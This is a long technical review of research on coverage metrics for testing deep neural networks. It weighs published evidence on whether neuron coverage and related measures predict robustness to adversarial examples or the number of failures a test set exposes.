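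Adding neurons can also raise coverage, this time including KMNC, NBC and SNAC. Suppose a test set covers 60 of a network's 100 neurons. Adding 100 copies of a covered neuron, all with outgoing weights of zero, raises NC from 60% to 80% without changing the network's answers. KMNC, NBC and SNAC are also averages over neurons, so copying the neuron that scores highest on each metric raises that metric.

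For these reasons, we can't infer a network's robustness directly from its coverage. The two could still be correlated across ordinarily trained networks, because ordinary training doesn't set scales arbitrarily, and the scales it produces might correlate with robustness.

### One hundred networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for that link in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using four families of network (LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet). They then made three retrained versions of each network, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time (FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, which alters the most influential pixels first). This gave them 100 networks. They measured eight coverage metrics on the standard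 test images and compared them with two kinds of robustness score.

The first was the CLEVER score. Robustness on a single image can be measured by the smallest change that alters the network's answer, but finding it exactly is too slow for large networks. CLEVER instead estimates a distance within which no change should alter the answer. It divides the winning class's lead over another class by the fastest rate at which changing the image could shrink that lead. If the lead is 6 and the fastest rate is 3 per unit of change, the score is 2. To estimate the rate, CLEVER samples gradients at random points near the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient. A higher score means more robustness, but because the score is an estimate, an attack within that distance may still change the answer. Computing it for one 22-layer GoogLeNet took 12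 hours on a graphics processor.

The second score, the Lipschitz constant, limits how far a network's output can move for a given change in its input, so lower is better. For a fully connected layer, Dong and colleagues sum the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and take the largest total. In a plain network, they multiply the results for all the layers. Suppose two hidden neurons have totals of 2 and 4, and one output neuron gives each of them a weight of 1. The hidden layer's result is 4 and the output layer's is 1 + 1 = 2, so the constant is 4 × 2 = 8, and changing every input by at most 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.8.

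This second score has the same weakness as neuron coverage. Halving the second hidden neuron's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weight changes the constant to 2 × 3 = 6 but doesn't change the network's answers. CLEVER doesn't have this problem because it uses only the network's outputs and how they change with the input, so its results should count for more.

Dong and colleagues measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs in which the network with higher coverage also has the higher robustness score, minus the share in which it has the lower one. If claim A were true, τ between NC and CLEVER would be clearly positive. It was negative on both sets of images, between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust in 58% to 65% of pairs. NC had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant.

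The other metrics did little better:

- On MNIST, none of them correlated significantly with either kind of robustness score.
- On CIFAR-10, KMNC, TKNC and one version of surprise coverage correlated negatively with CLEVER.
- The only positive correlation with robustness was a weak one between SNAC and CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

Dong and colleagues used four scores (the Lipschitz constant and three versions of CLEVER), eight coverage metrics and two sets of images, which gives 64 possible correlations. About three of these would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so the single result for SNAC is weak evidence. The negative results for NC also need some caution. By the standard formula, τ has to reach about 0.18 to be significant with 56 networks and 0.20 with 44, but the formula assumes that the networks are independent, and these came in groups of four closely related ones.

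Several of the coverage metrics largely duplicate each other. NC, KMNC, TKNC and both versions of surprise coverage were positively correlated across the networks, so their failures to predict robustness are not five independent findings. NBC and SNAC were correlated with each other but had little correlation with the rest.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether retraining helped more when the added images raised coverage more. For each retrained network, they compared the rise in coverage from adding the adversarial examples to the test set with the change in robustness after retraining. The only correlation they found was a negative one on CIFAR-10, between the change in TKNC and the change in CLEVER. Its sign is uncertain because their wording leaves it unclear which coverage figure they subtracted from which. How well retraining preserved or improved ordinary accuracy was a better guide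 on CIFAR-10, where it correlated moderately with the gain in CLEVER, but this did not hold on MNIST.

*An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the published version of this work, acknowledges that it had few data points, that robustness scores are imperfect, and that it assumed coverage means the same thing in networks with different structures. This assumption is especially doubtful because GoogLeNets often gave correlations opposite to those for the LeNets and VGGs.

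### How much depends on the architecture

In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), Li, Mao and colleagues at Hainan University measured how coverage varies between architectures. They trained ten networks, the LeNets on MNIST and the others on CIFAR-10, and ran the standard test images through them. The table gives some of their results.

| Network | NC, t = 0.3 | NC, t = 0.75 | KMNC, k = 1,000 |
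|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 55% | 24% | 60% |
| LeNet-4 | 74% | 59% | 54% |
| LeNet-5 | 83% | 67% | 59% |
| VGG-11 | 88% | 48% | 88% |
| VGG-13 | 87% | 47% | 88% |
| VGG-16 | 89% | 46% | 85% |
| VGG-19 | 88% | 42% | 86% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 75% | 82% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.4% | 72% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 59% | 82% |

Li and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage (NC) falls as networks get deeper. At t = 0.75, it does fall in the VGGs and ResNets, but it rises steeply with depth in the LeNets. At t = 0.3, depth has almost no effect on coverage in the VGGs. The ranking of networks again depends on the metric. ResNet-18 has much higher NC than VGG-11 at t = 0.75, but lower KMNC.

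Li and colleagues didn't measure robustness, and with one network per architecture they couldn't separate the effect of depth from chance variation in training. Still, the differences between families are large, which makes the results from the hundred networks harder to interpret. Suppose ResNets have high coverage and, for unrelated reasons, low CLEVER scores, while VGGs have the reverse. Coverage and robustness would then be negatively correlated across all the networks, even if the more robust networks within each family had higher coverage.

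The negative correlations are evidence against using coverage to choose between networks. Someone choosing between a VGG and a ResNet needs a measure that works across architectures, and in this comparison the network with higher neuron coverage was slightly more often the less robust one. The correlations don't show that coverage makes a network fragile, so they don't justify lowering a network's coverage to make it more robust.

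Correlations across networks also aren't evidence for or against claim B, because Dong and colleagues gave every network for a task the same test images. They don't establish what happens when someone trains a network for coverage, either. Yan and colleagues tested that directly, and Yang and colleagues later repeated and extended their experiments.

A cleaner test of claim A would be to train many networks with the same architecture but different degrees of robustness, then compare their coverage with their attack success rates.

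### Coverage in a reinforcement-learning task

*Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks that learned by trial and error on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Each step loses one point, reaching the top earns ten, and an attempt ends after at most 200 steps. The study measured success at the task rather than robustness, so it is only indirect evidence on claim A.

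The first network had higher cumulative coverage in training (95% on average, against 86% for the second), but it reached the top in only 42% of its test attempts, compared with 77% for the second. In the test attempts, the second network had higher coverage. But it also made about twice as many attempts (74,240 against 37,260), and cumulative coverage can only rise with more attempts, so its higher coverage doesn't support claim A either.

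Within each network, coverage per attempt was negatively correlated with reward, at −0.06 for the first network and −0.56 for the second. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that exploring many different actions activates more neurons but earns less reward. But random exploration dropped to its minimum of 1% within the first hundred of their 1,000 training attempts, so it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The length of the attempts may matter more. A low reward means a long attempt, and if a neuron counted as covered when it was active at any step, long attempts had more chances to cover neurons, just as larger test sets do.

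### Activation measures that do better

Measures based on activations can correlate with robustness. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) considered neuron coverage an inaccurate way to judge networks, so they measured how much neurons' outputs change when small random noise is added to an image. They compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones, keeping the architecture fixed, as a good test of claim A should. Under a PGD attack, the ordinary network got every image wrong on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the other two got about 94% right on MNIST and about 47% on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the noise changed neurons' outputs more in the ordinary network.

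Three networks per set of images is a small sample, and scaling individual neurons would alter this measure too, because neurons with larger outputs contribute more to the total change. Pu and colleagues measure how stable the activations are when the input changes slightly, which is much closer to the definition of robustness than counting how many neurons a test set activates, as coverage does.

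Liu, Tian and colleagues give the best evidence for something like claim A in *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023). They multiply each neuron's activation by a gradient that measures how strongly the neuron affects the network's output, and squeeze the result into a range from 0 to 1. They then measure how much of this range the training data covers well, and average over the neurons. Multiplying a neuron's activation by c divides its gradient by c, so the scaling cancels out. Extra neurons could still distort the measure, because it is an average.

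Liu and colleagues found that networks with higher coverage of this kind tended to be more accurate on images of an unfamiliar type, such as sketches when the training data were photographs. The correlation was positive for every architecture and collection of images they tried. For one architecture, the vision transformer ViT-b16, coverage predicted the ranking of networks on unfamiliar images better than accuracy on familiar images did. But handling a new style of image is a different kind of robustness from resisting attacks, and a network that recognizes sketches may still misclassify a photograph that someone has altered to fool it.

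## Do test sets with higher coverage find more failures?

Claim B is that, on a given network, a test set with higher coverage is more thorough. Researchers test it by building many test sets for one network, measuring the coverage of each, and checking whether the sets with higher coverage expose more failures. The result depends on what they count as a failure and whether the test sets are the same size.

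### Larger test sets raise both figures

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of images right, and a tester draws some random test sets of 100 images and others of 1,000. The small sets will contain about 5 mistakes each and the large ones about 50. With k = 1,000, KMNC can't exceed 10% for the small sets but can go far higher for the large ones. Coverage and the number of mistakes will therefore be strongly correlated across all the sets, even though an image from a high-coverage set is no more likely to be misclassified than one from a low-coverage set.

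Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, measured how test set size affects coverage on ResNet-20. A random half of the CIFAR-10 test set (5,000 images) gave a KMNC of 58.53%, and adding the other half raised it to 64.50%. The network's accuracy was 91.45%, so doubling the set would also have raised the number of mistakes from about 430 to about 855. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples instead of the other half raised coverage slightly less, to 63.83%.

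This weakens some of the original evidence for these metrics. Ma and colleagues measured coverage on an ordinary test set, added an equal number of adversarial examples, and treated the rise in coverage as a sign that the metric responds to such inputs. The paper that introduced surprise coverage used the same method. In both cases, the enlarged test set was twice the size of the original. A fair comparison keeps the size fixed and measures the share of inputs that the network gets wrong.

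### Why failures may not follow coverage

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why coverage helps in testing ordinary software. First, inputs that run the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together, so a tester needs only a few from each part. In the postage program, for example, any parcel above 20 kg would have exposed the bug. Second, covering more parts means trying more varied inputs, which may reach rare errors.

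The first reason can be put in terms of variance. Let H be 1 if the network classifies an input correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a coverage metric divides the inputs into regions. Then

variance of H = average variance of H within the regions + variance of the regions' accuracies.

Suppose half of the inputs fall in a region where the network is always right, and half in a region where it is right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 80% and the total variance is 0.16, of which 0.12 is within the regions and 0.04 is between them. A tester who draws equal numbers from each region removes the variance between regions, and so needs 25% fewer labeled images than one who samples at random to estimate accuracy equally precisely. This saving comes from the difference in accuracy between the regions, so there would be none if accuracy were 80% in both.

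In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported a preliminary experiment on two datasets. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space of activations that coverage metrics define, while ordinary images were very sparse in it.

The regions are too coarse for finding adversarial examples. If a region contains both a correctly classified image and an adversarial example, testing the first covers the region but gives no information about the second. A tester could cover every region and miss all the adversarial examples in them.

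The regions are too fine for finding natural mistakes, which are ordinary images that the network gets wrong. If the ranges of ten neurons are each divided into ten sections, there are ten billion regions, one for each combination of sections, and 10,000 test images can reach at most one in a million of them. At 95% accuracy, the network misclassifies only 500 of those images. Most regions contain no ordinary image that anyone has collected, so a tester can't look for natural mistakes by filling the regions one by one. KMNC avoids the ten billion combinations by counting each neuron's sections separately, but then a misclassified image adds nothing to coverage if other images have already reached every section it reaches.

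Li and colleagues concluded that coverage-guided tools probably found failures because they were searching for adversarial examples, not because their coverage was high. This fits the DeepXplore runs described earlier, which found more disagreements with the coverage term switched off. But two datasets are weak evidence for a general conclusion, and coverage could still correlate with failures in practice even if this explanation is correct.

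### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues looked for a correlation between coverage and failures found in nine pairs of network and dataset, including two driving networks, a speech recognizer, and two large classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each pair, they made as many adversarial examples as there were test inputs. They then built 500 test sets of equal size for each attack. They drew a random share of each set, from none to all, from the adversarial examples and the rest from the ordinary inputs. They repeated this with sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs, and the size made little difference to the results.

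The study compared five structural metrics, which count parts of the network, with two versions of surprise coverage. The likelihood version scores an input by how unusual its activations are compared with those of training inputs in the class the network predicts. The distance version finds the nearest training input of that class, then compares that training input's distance from the test input with its distance from the nearest training input of another class.

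The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the share of adversarial examples in sets of 1,000 images. The Carlini-Wagner attack generated the adversarial examples. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | NC | TKNC | KMNC | NBC | SNAC | Surprise (likelihood) | Surprise (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
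| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.18 | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.68 | −0.34 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.74 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 | −0.71 | 0.24 | −0.34 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

For the five structural metrics, the correlations are mostly small and often negative. They would be clearly positive throughout if claim B held for adversarial failures. Across all 29 combinations of network and attack, KMNC's correlation was negative in 13 and at least 0.4 in only one. SNAC did best of the five, with a correlation of at least 0.4 in five combinations. Using the share of inputs that the network got wrong gave nearly the same results, because the network misclassified most of the adversarial examples.

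Sign-sign coverage was too slow to include in the full study, so Chen and colleagues tested it separately on VGG-16 with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, sets with more adversarial examples tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). This result covers only one network and one attack, but it doesn't support the idea that a stricter metric would do better.

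The likelihood version of surprise coverage did better on some networks, with correlations of 0.91 for LeNet-5 and up to 0.99 for the driving networks, but it did badly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its success elsewhere depended on the maximum score that counts. Chen and colleagues had set this to the highest score of any test input. When they lowered it to exclude the top 10% of scores, the correlations for ResNet-20 fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to between −0.83 and −0.86. Adversarial examples often have the highest scores, so a lower maximum removes many of them from the count. The maximum is meant to exclude inputs unrelated to the task, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic signs, but nobody has published a rule for choosing it.

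For VGG-16, many adversarial examples had higher surprise scores than ordinary images, but their scores were close together and fell in only a few sections. Turning the scores into a coverage figure therefore lost most of the information in them.

Chen and colleagues also built test sets from ordinary inputs alone. In 45 of 61 combinations of network and metric, coverage had no significant correlation with the share of mistakes. The correlation was weakly positive in 13 and negative in three. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because random sets of ordinary inputs all contain nearly the same share of mistakes, and even a useful metric will have trouble predicting such small differences. LeNet-5, for example, gets about 13 images wrong in every 1,000, and chance usually moves that number by only four or so.

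### When coverage does track something

The same team later rewrote the study and reached a conclusion more favorable to coverage metrics. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used ten pairs of network and dataset and test sets of 800 inputs, with error rates from 0 to 70%. This time, every test set for a classifier contained all the classes.

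With all classes present, the structural metrics again did not predict the share of wrong answers. The correlations were also unstable. For one driving network, neuron coverage had a correlation of 0.65 with failures when the researchers blocked out parts of the pictures and −0.76 when they changed the lighting.

The two versions of the study report opposite correlations for the same metric. For LeNet-5 and the Carlini-Wagner attack, KMNC's correlation with wrong answers was 0.27 in the first version and −0.94 in the second. For VGG-16 it went from about 0.11 to −0.95. Yan and colleagues say the negative figures arise because misclassified inputs push activations towards the ends of the training ranges, where they fall into a small number of sections. This doesn't explain the positive figures in the first version. For the second version, the team replaced its own KMNC code with code from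 the metric's inventors, trained new networks and built the test sets differently, and any of these changes could be responsible. Testers can't rely on a correlation that changes this much between two studies by the same people.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether coverage reflects the variety of a test set. They divided each dataset's classes into ten groups and built sets of 800 images from one to ten of these groups, with exactly half the images misclassified in every set. Across six image classifiers and four attacks, neuron coverage correlated with the number of groups at 0.65 to 1.00, and TKNC at 0.72 to 1.00. KMNC's correlations were less consistent, ranging from 0.01 to 0.99, while NBC and SNAC often fell as variety increased.

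This is the best evidence for claim B, and it agrees with the finding of Pei and colleagues that different digits activate different neurons. The correlations make the metrics look better than they are, because each compares only ten medians, one for each number of groups, and leaves out the differences between individual test sets. Coverage also levelled off as the number of classes grew. Still, a test set that omits half of the classes will probably have lower neuron coverage than one of the same size that includes them all. This supports the weak reading of claim B, that low coverage can expose a gap. But a tester with labels could find a gap this large just by counting the classes.

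Coverage also predicted failures in narrow test sets. In sets from a single group of classes, the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of wrong answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.96. If every image shows a 3 and the network mistakes one for an 8, that image probably activates neurons that respond to 8s, which no other image in the set has covered. In a set with all ten digits, real 8s have already covered those neurons, so the misclassified 3 adds no coverage.

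That is a sensible explanation, but it limits the practical value of the result. In the datasets with ten classes, each group is a single class. A tester who knows that every image shows a 3 can find all the mistakes without a coverage metric, by looking for answers other than 3. The result is more interesting for CIFAR-100, where each group contains ten classes. There the correlations for neuron coverage were 0.67 to 0.76, but those for KMNC ranged from −0.53 to 0.66, depending on the attack.

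### Mistakes and faults

So far, each wrong answer has counted as one failure. Suppose one test set exposes 40 mistakes, all of them 4s with closed tops that the network misclassifies as 9s, and another exposes 15 mistakes of ten different kinds. A developer would learn more from the second set, because the 40 mistakes in the first may share a single cause, and retraining on a few closed 4s might correct them all.

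Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore tried to count faults, meaning distinct causes of mistakes. A network has no faulty line of code to point to, so they grouped similar mistakes and treated each group as one fault:

1. They collected all the training and test images that the network misclassified.
2. They ran each image through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and recorded 512 of its activations as a description of the image. They added the correct class and the wrong answer.
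3. They compressed these descriptions into fewer numbers and used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of similar mistakes. They discarded the mistakes that belonged to no group.

For LeNet-5 on MNIST, about 9,300 mistakes formed 85 groups. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, about 3,600 mistakes formed 177.

To check whether the groups were meaningful, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took each of the ten largest in turn, retrained ResNet20 on its original data plus 85% of the group's images, and tested it on the remaining 15%. The original network had misclassified all of these images. On average, the retrained networks classified 69% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 30% of the images in other groups. For a 12-layer network, the figures were 67% and 28%. Mistakes in one group therefore seem to have more in common with each other than with the rest. But the descriptions included the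 correct class and the network's wrong answer, so a group could simply be cats that the network takes for dogs, and those mistakes may have several causes.

They compared coverage with measures of how varied the images themselves are. The best of these was geometric diversity. Each image becomes a list of features from VGG-16, which forms one row of a matrix V, and the diversity of the set is

G = det(V × Vᵀ),

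the squared volume of the shape whose edges are the rows. With only two images and two features, that shape is a parallelogram. Images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have nothing in common and give G = 1. Images with features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are more alike and give G = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and two identical images give zero. A tester can calculate G without labels and without running the network under test. The formula does require removing duplicates, and the set must have fewer images than features.

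For each network, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of ordinary images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. At each size, they correlated each measure with the number of faults in the set. The table covers four of their six network-dataset pairs, which gives 20 correlations for each measure.

| Measure | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
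| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| TKNC | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| KMNC | −0.13 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| NC | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| NBC | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Geometric diversity was the most consistent predictor of faults, and both versions of surprise coverage did worse than TKNC on average. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated. This slightly understates the results for TKNC, which had a positive correlation in all 20 cases, though a significant one in only four, and did about as well as the simpler measure of diversity.

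Geometric diversity isn't a strong predictor either. Its rank correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ranking of the test sets. Even that might be inflated, because the faults and the diversity measure were both derived from VGG-16's features, and sets that spread widely across those features might reach more groups of mistakes for that reason alone. The researchers checked for this on two networks by clustering all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, and counting how many clusters each set reached. That count did not predict the number of faults, which makes this explanation less likely, though a check with a different feature extractor would be more direct.

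The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of wrong answers and either coverage or diversity. Diversity did better than coverage only when they counted faults instead. None of these measures would give much help to a tester who wants to know how often the network fails.

Researchers still disagree about how to decide which test set is better. In a critique of neural coverage (NLC), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) question the ranking of test sets that the metric's 2023 evaluation used as ground truth. If that ranking is wrong, a metric can match it closely without giving higher scores to the test sets that find more failures.

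### Confidence as a rival measure

A simpler way to look for failures is to start with the inputs the network is unsure about. A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and an image with 51% for "cat" and 49% for "dog" is more likely to be a mistake than one with 99% for "cat". *DeepGini* uses these probabilities to rank inputs, so that testers can label the likely mistakes first.

Li and colleagues used a network's confidence for a related task, estimating its accuracy from a small number of labeled images. To concentrate on uncertain cases, they took 20% of their sample from the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence, 40% from the next 10%, and 40% from the lowest 10%. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, this method needed about a fifth as many labels as random sampling to give an equally precise estimate.

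They then swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, for example 8 and 0, which cut the network's accuracy on the ordinary test images from 98.7% to between 77% and 80%. After this change, sampling by confidence needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling, because the network was confidently wrong about the swapped digits and most of its mistakes were in the group that the method sampled least. Confidence is therefore a good guide to mistakes a network is unsure about, but not to those it has learned from bad data.

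Activations can help here if a tester uses them differently than coverage metrics do. Li and colleagues divided the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections, as KMNC would. They then chose a sample whose activations fell in each section about as often as those of the full set of unlabeled inputs, rather than one that reached as many sections as possible. They point out that maximising coverage gives rare combinations of sections as much weight as common ones.

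The method was designed to estimate how often a network fails. On average, it beat random sampling in all 20 experiments, including those with swapped labels, blocked or relit driving scenes, and low-resolution ImageNet photographs. It needed 38% to 71% as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. However, a sample that is good for estimating the failure rate will contain few of the rare failures that coverage metrics were meant to expose.

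## Why does adding perturbed inputs raise coverage?

Adding more ordinary images to a test set raises coverage, and so can adding perturbed images that the network still classifies correctly. However, much of the early support for KMNC, NBC and SNAC came from a 2018 experiment in which Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets, saw coverage rise, and took this as a sign that higher coverage is associated with finding more defects.

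### The DeepGauge experiment

Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of the 10,000 MNIST test images on LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. They then made 10,000 adversarial examples with each of four attacks: FGSM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. They added each batch separately to the original test set and measured coverage again on the combined 20,000 images. The table shows some of the results for LeNet-4.

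| Metric | Test set alone | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 62.2% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.9% |

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,000 ImageNet photographs on VGG-19 and ResNet-50, leaving out JSMA because they couldn't get it to run on such large networks. Adding BIM inputs raised ResNet-50's SNAC from 4.7% to 13.1%. Plain neuron coverage hardly changed in any of these tests, which they considered a weakness of the metric.

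Ma and colleagues argued that because adversarial examples expose defects, raising coverage "could to some extent enhance the fault detection ability" of a test set. They added that higher coverage doesn't always lead to new defects, in neural networks or in ordinary software. On the project's website, they also wrote that a test set is more likely to detect defects if it produces more top-k patterns. However, the number of patterns depends mostly on the number of images.

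The argument concludes that raising coverage will turn up failures, but the experiment showed the converse, that adding failures usually raised coverage. The experiment also changed three things at once, and only the last relates to defects: the enlarged test sets had twice as many images, half of the images were perturbed, and the perturbed images were chosen to make the network fail.

### What more ordinary images would do

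The following calculation, which is this reference's own, gives the SNAC to expect from ordinary images. If N training images and n test images are independent draws from the same distribution, and no two of them give a neuron the same activation, then each of the N + n images is equally likely to produce that neuron's highest activation. The neuron counts towards SNAC if that image is a test image, which has a probability of n ÷ (N + n). With three training images and one test image, for example, the probability is 1/4.

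SNAC is an average over neurons, so

expected SNAC = n ÷ (N + n).

Neither the shape of the distribution nor any dependence between neurons affects expected SNAC. With 50,000 training images, it is 16.7% for 10,000 test images and 28.6% for 20,000. These figures would be the same even if the network classified every image correctly.

The same reasoning applies to the lower end of the range, except for ReLU neurons with a training minimum of zero. If every neuron is like this, expected NBC is half of expected SNAC.

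The next table compares the calculation with published results for unmodified test sets. The results come from DeepGauge, *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018), which introduced surprise coverage, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021; conference version 2023).

| Network and images | Source | Training images | Test images | Calculated SNAC | Published SNAC |
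|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | Ma and colleagues | 60,000 | 10,000 | 14.3% | 38.5% |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | Ma and colleagues | 60,000 | 10,000 | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Ma and colleagues | 60,000 | 10,000 | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Ma and colleagues | 1.4 million | 5,000 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ma and colleagues | 1.4 million | 5,000 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
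| Five-layer network, MNIST | *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing* | 50,000 | 10,000 | 16.7% | 10.9% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing* | 50,000 | 10,000 | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Yuan and colleagues | 50,000 | 10,000 | 16.7% | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Yuan and colleagues | 50,000 | 10,000 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | Yuan and colleagues | 50,000 | 10,000 | 16.7% | 0% |

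The calculation is close for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, somewhat high for the two networks in the surprise paper, and badly wrong for the rest. LeNet-1 has only 52 neurons, so a few unusual ones can change its figure a lot, but that can't explain results on ImageNet that are more than ten times too high. Perhaps the sampled photographs differed systematically from the training data.

The near-zero figures from Yuan and colleagues are as far off in the other direction. One possible reason is that training fits the weights to the training images, so a network may produce stronger activations for them than for new images of the same kind. Randomly shifting or flipping the training images, a common practice, could also widen the ranges. Either would break the assumption that training and test activations come from the same distribution.

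So the formula can't predict the result of a particular experiment, but it is a useful baseline. It shows that a SNAC of 10% or 15% can occur without unusual inputs or defects. Some neurons will exceed their training maximum because each of the 10,000 test inputs is another chance to do so.

DeepGauge lacked a control that added ordinary images to the test set instead of adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues could have held back 10,000 of the MNIST training images for this. With the other 50,000 used to find the ranges, SNAC should then rise from 16.7% to 28.6%. If they used all 60,000 training images to find the ranges and added 10,000 newly collected digits to the test set, SNAC should rise from 14.3% to 25.0%, or by 10.7 percentage points. The adversarial examples raised SNAC by less than that in 11 of the 12 combinations of LeNet and attack. The exception was JSMA on LeNet-4, where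 SNAC rose by 14.2 points.

Adversarial examples may raise SNAC less than new images would because they are near-copies of images already in the test set. If the original image didn't push a neuron past its limit, a slightly altered version often won't either. This would explain why adding 10,000 Carlini-Wagner examples did not change SNAC for either LeNet-4 or LeNet-5.

KMNC also rises with the number of images. If a neuron's activations were spread evenly over k sections, n images would cover an expected share of 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. For k = 10,000, that is 63% with 10,000 images and 86% with 20,000. Real activations bunch together, so actual coverage is lower, but it still rises as images are added. Near-copies are enough to raise it, because each section is only a ten-thousandth of the neuron's range and a tiny change in activation can reach a new one. On ResNet-50, the three attacks raised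 KMNC from 22.8% to 29.3%, 29.6% and 29.4%. The attacks were very different, so these similar results suggest that the number of images mattered more than the kind of perturbation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on ResNet-20, ordinary images raised KMNC slightly more than adversarial ones, which also suggests this.

### How far an attack pushes the activations

Some of the rises in SNAC are too large for this explanation. Doubling a test set with images of the same kind can at most double its expected SNAC, because the second half covers no more neurons on average than the first. That would have raised ResNet-50's SNAC from 4.7% to at most 9.4%, but adding BIM images raised it to 13.1%. The perturbation itself must have pushed activations beyond their training limits.

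The experiment in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* helps separate this effect from the effect of failures. It started with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and added 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five attacks in turn, so the final set had 15,000 images, compared with 20,000 in DeepGauge. Two of the attacks were versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the network's answer changes, while BIM-B keeps altering the image for a fixed number of steps. The table gives the network's accuracy on each attack's images and the SNAC of the growing test set.

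| Images added | Network's accuracy on this attack | SNAC after adding them |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.6% |
| FGSM | 6.1% | 13.7% |
| BIM-A | 0% | 13.8% |
| BIM-B | 0% | 47.1% |
| JSMA | 2.7% | 47.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.3% | 47.7% |

By the formula above, 1,000 ordinary images would add about 1.3 points at each step. BIM-B added 33 points. The other four attacks added less than ordinary images would, although the network got at least 94% of their images wrong.

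The comparison between BIM-A and BIM-B is the most informative. Both fooled the network every time, so a metric that tracked failures should have risen by similar amounts. Instead, SNAC rose by 0.1 points for BIM-A and 33.3 for BIM-B. On MNIST, it did not rise for BIM-A and rose by 34 points for BIM-B. The order of the steps may have held down the figures for JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, since BIM-B had already covered many neurons, but BIM-A came before BIM-B, so this does not explain its low figure. SNAC seems to depend on how far an attack pushes the activations, which can keep increasing long after the network misclassifies the input.

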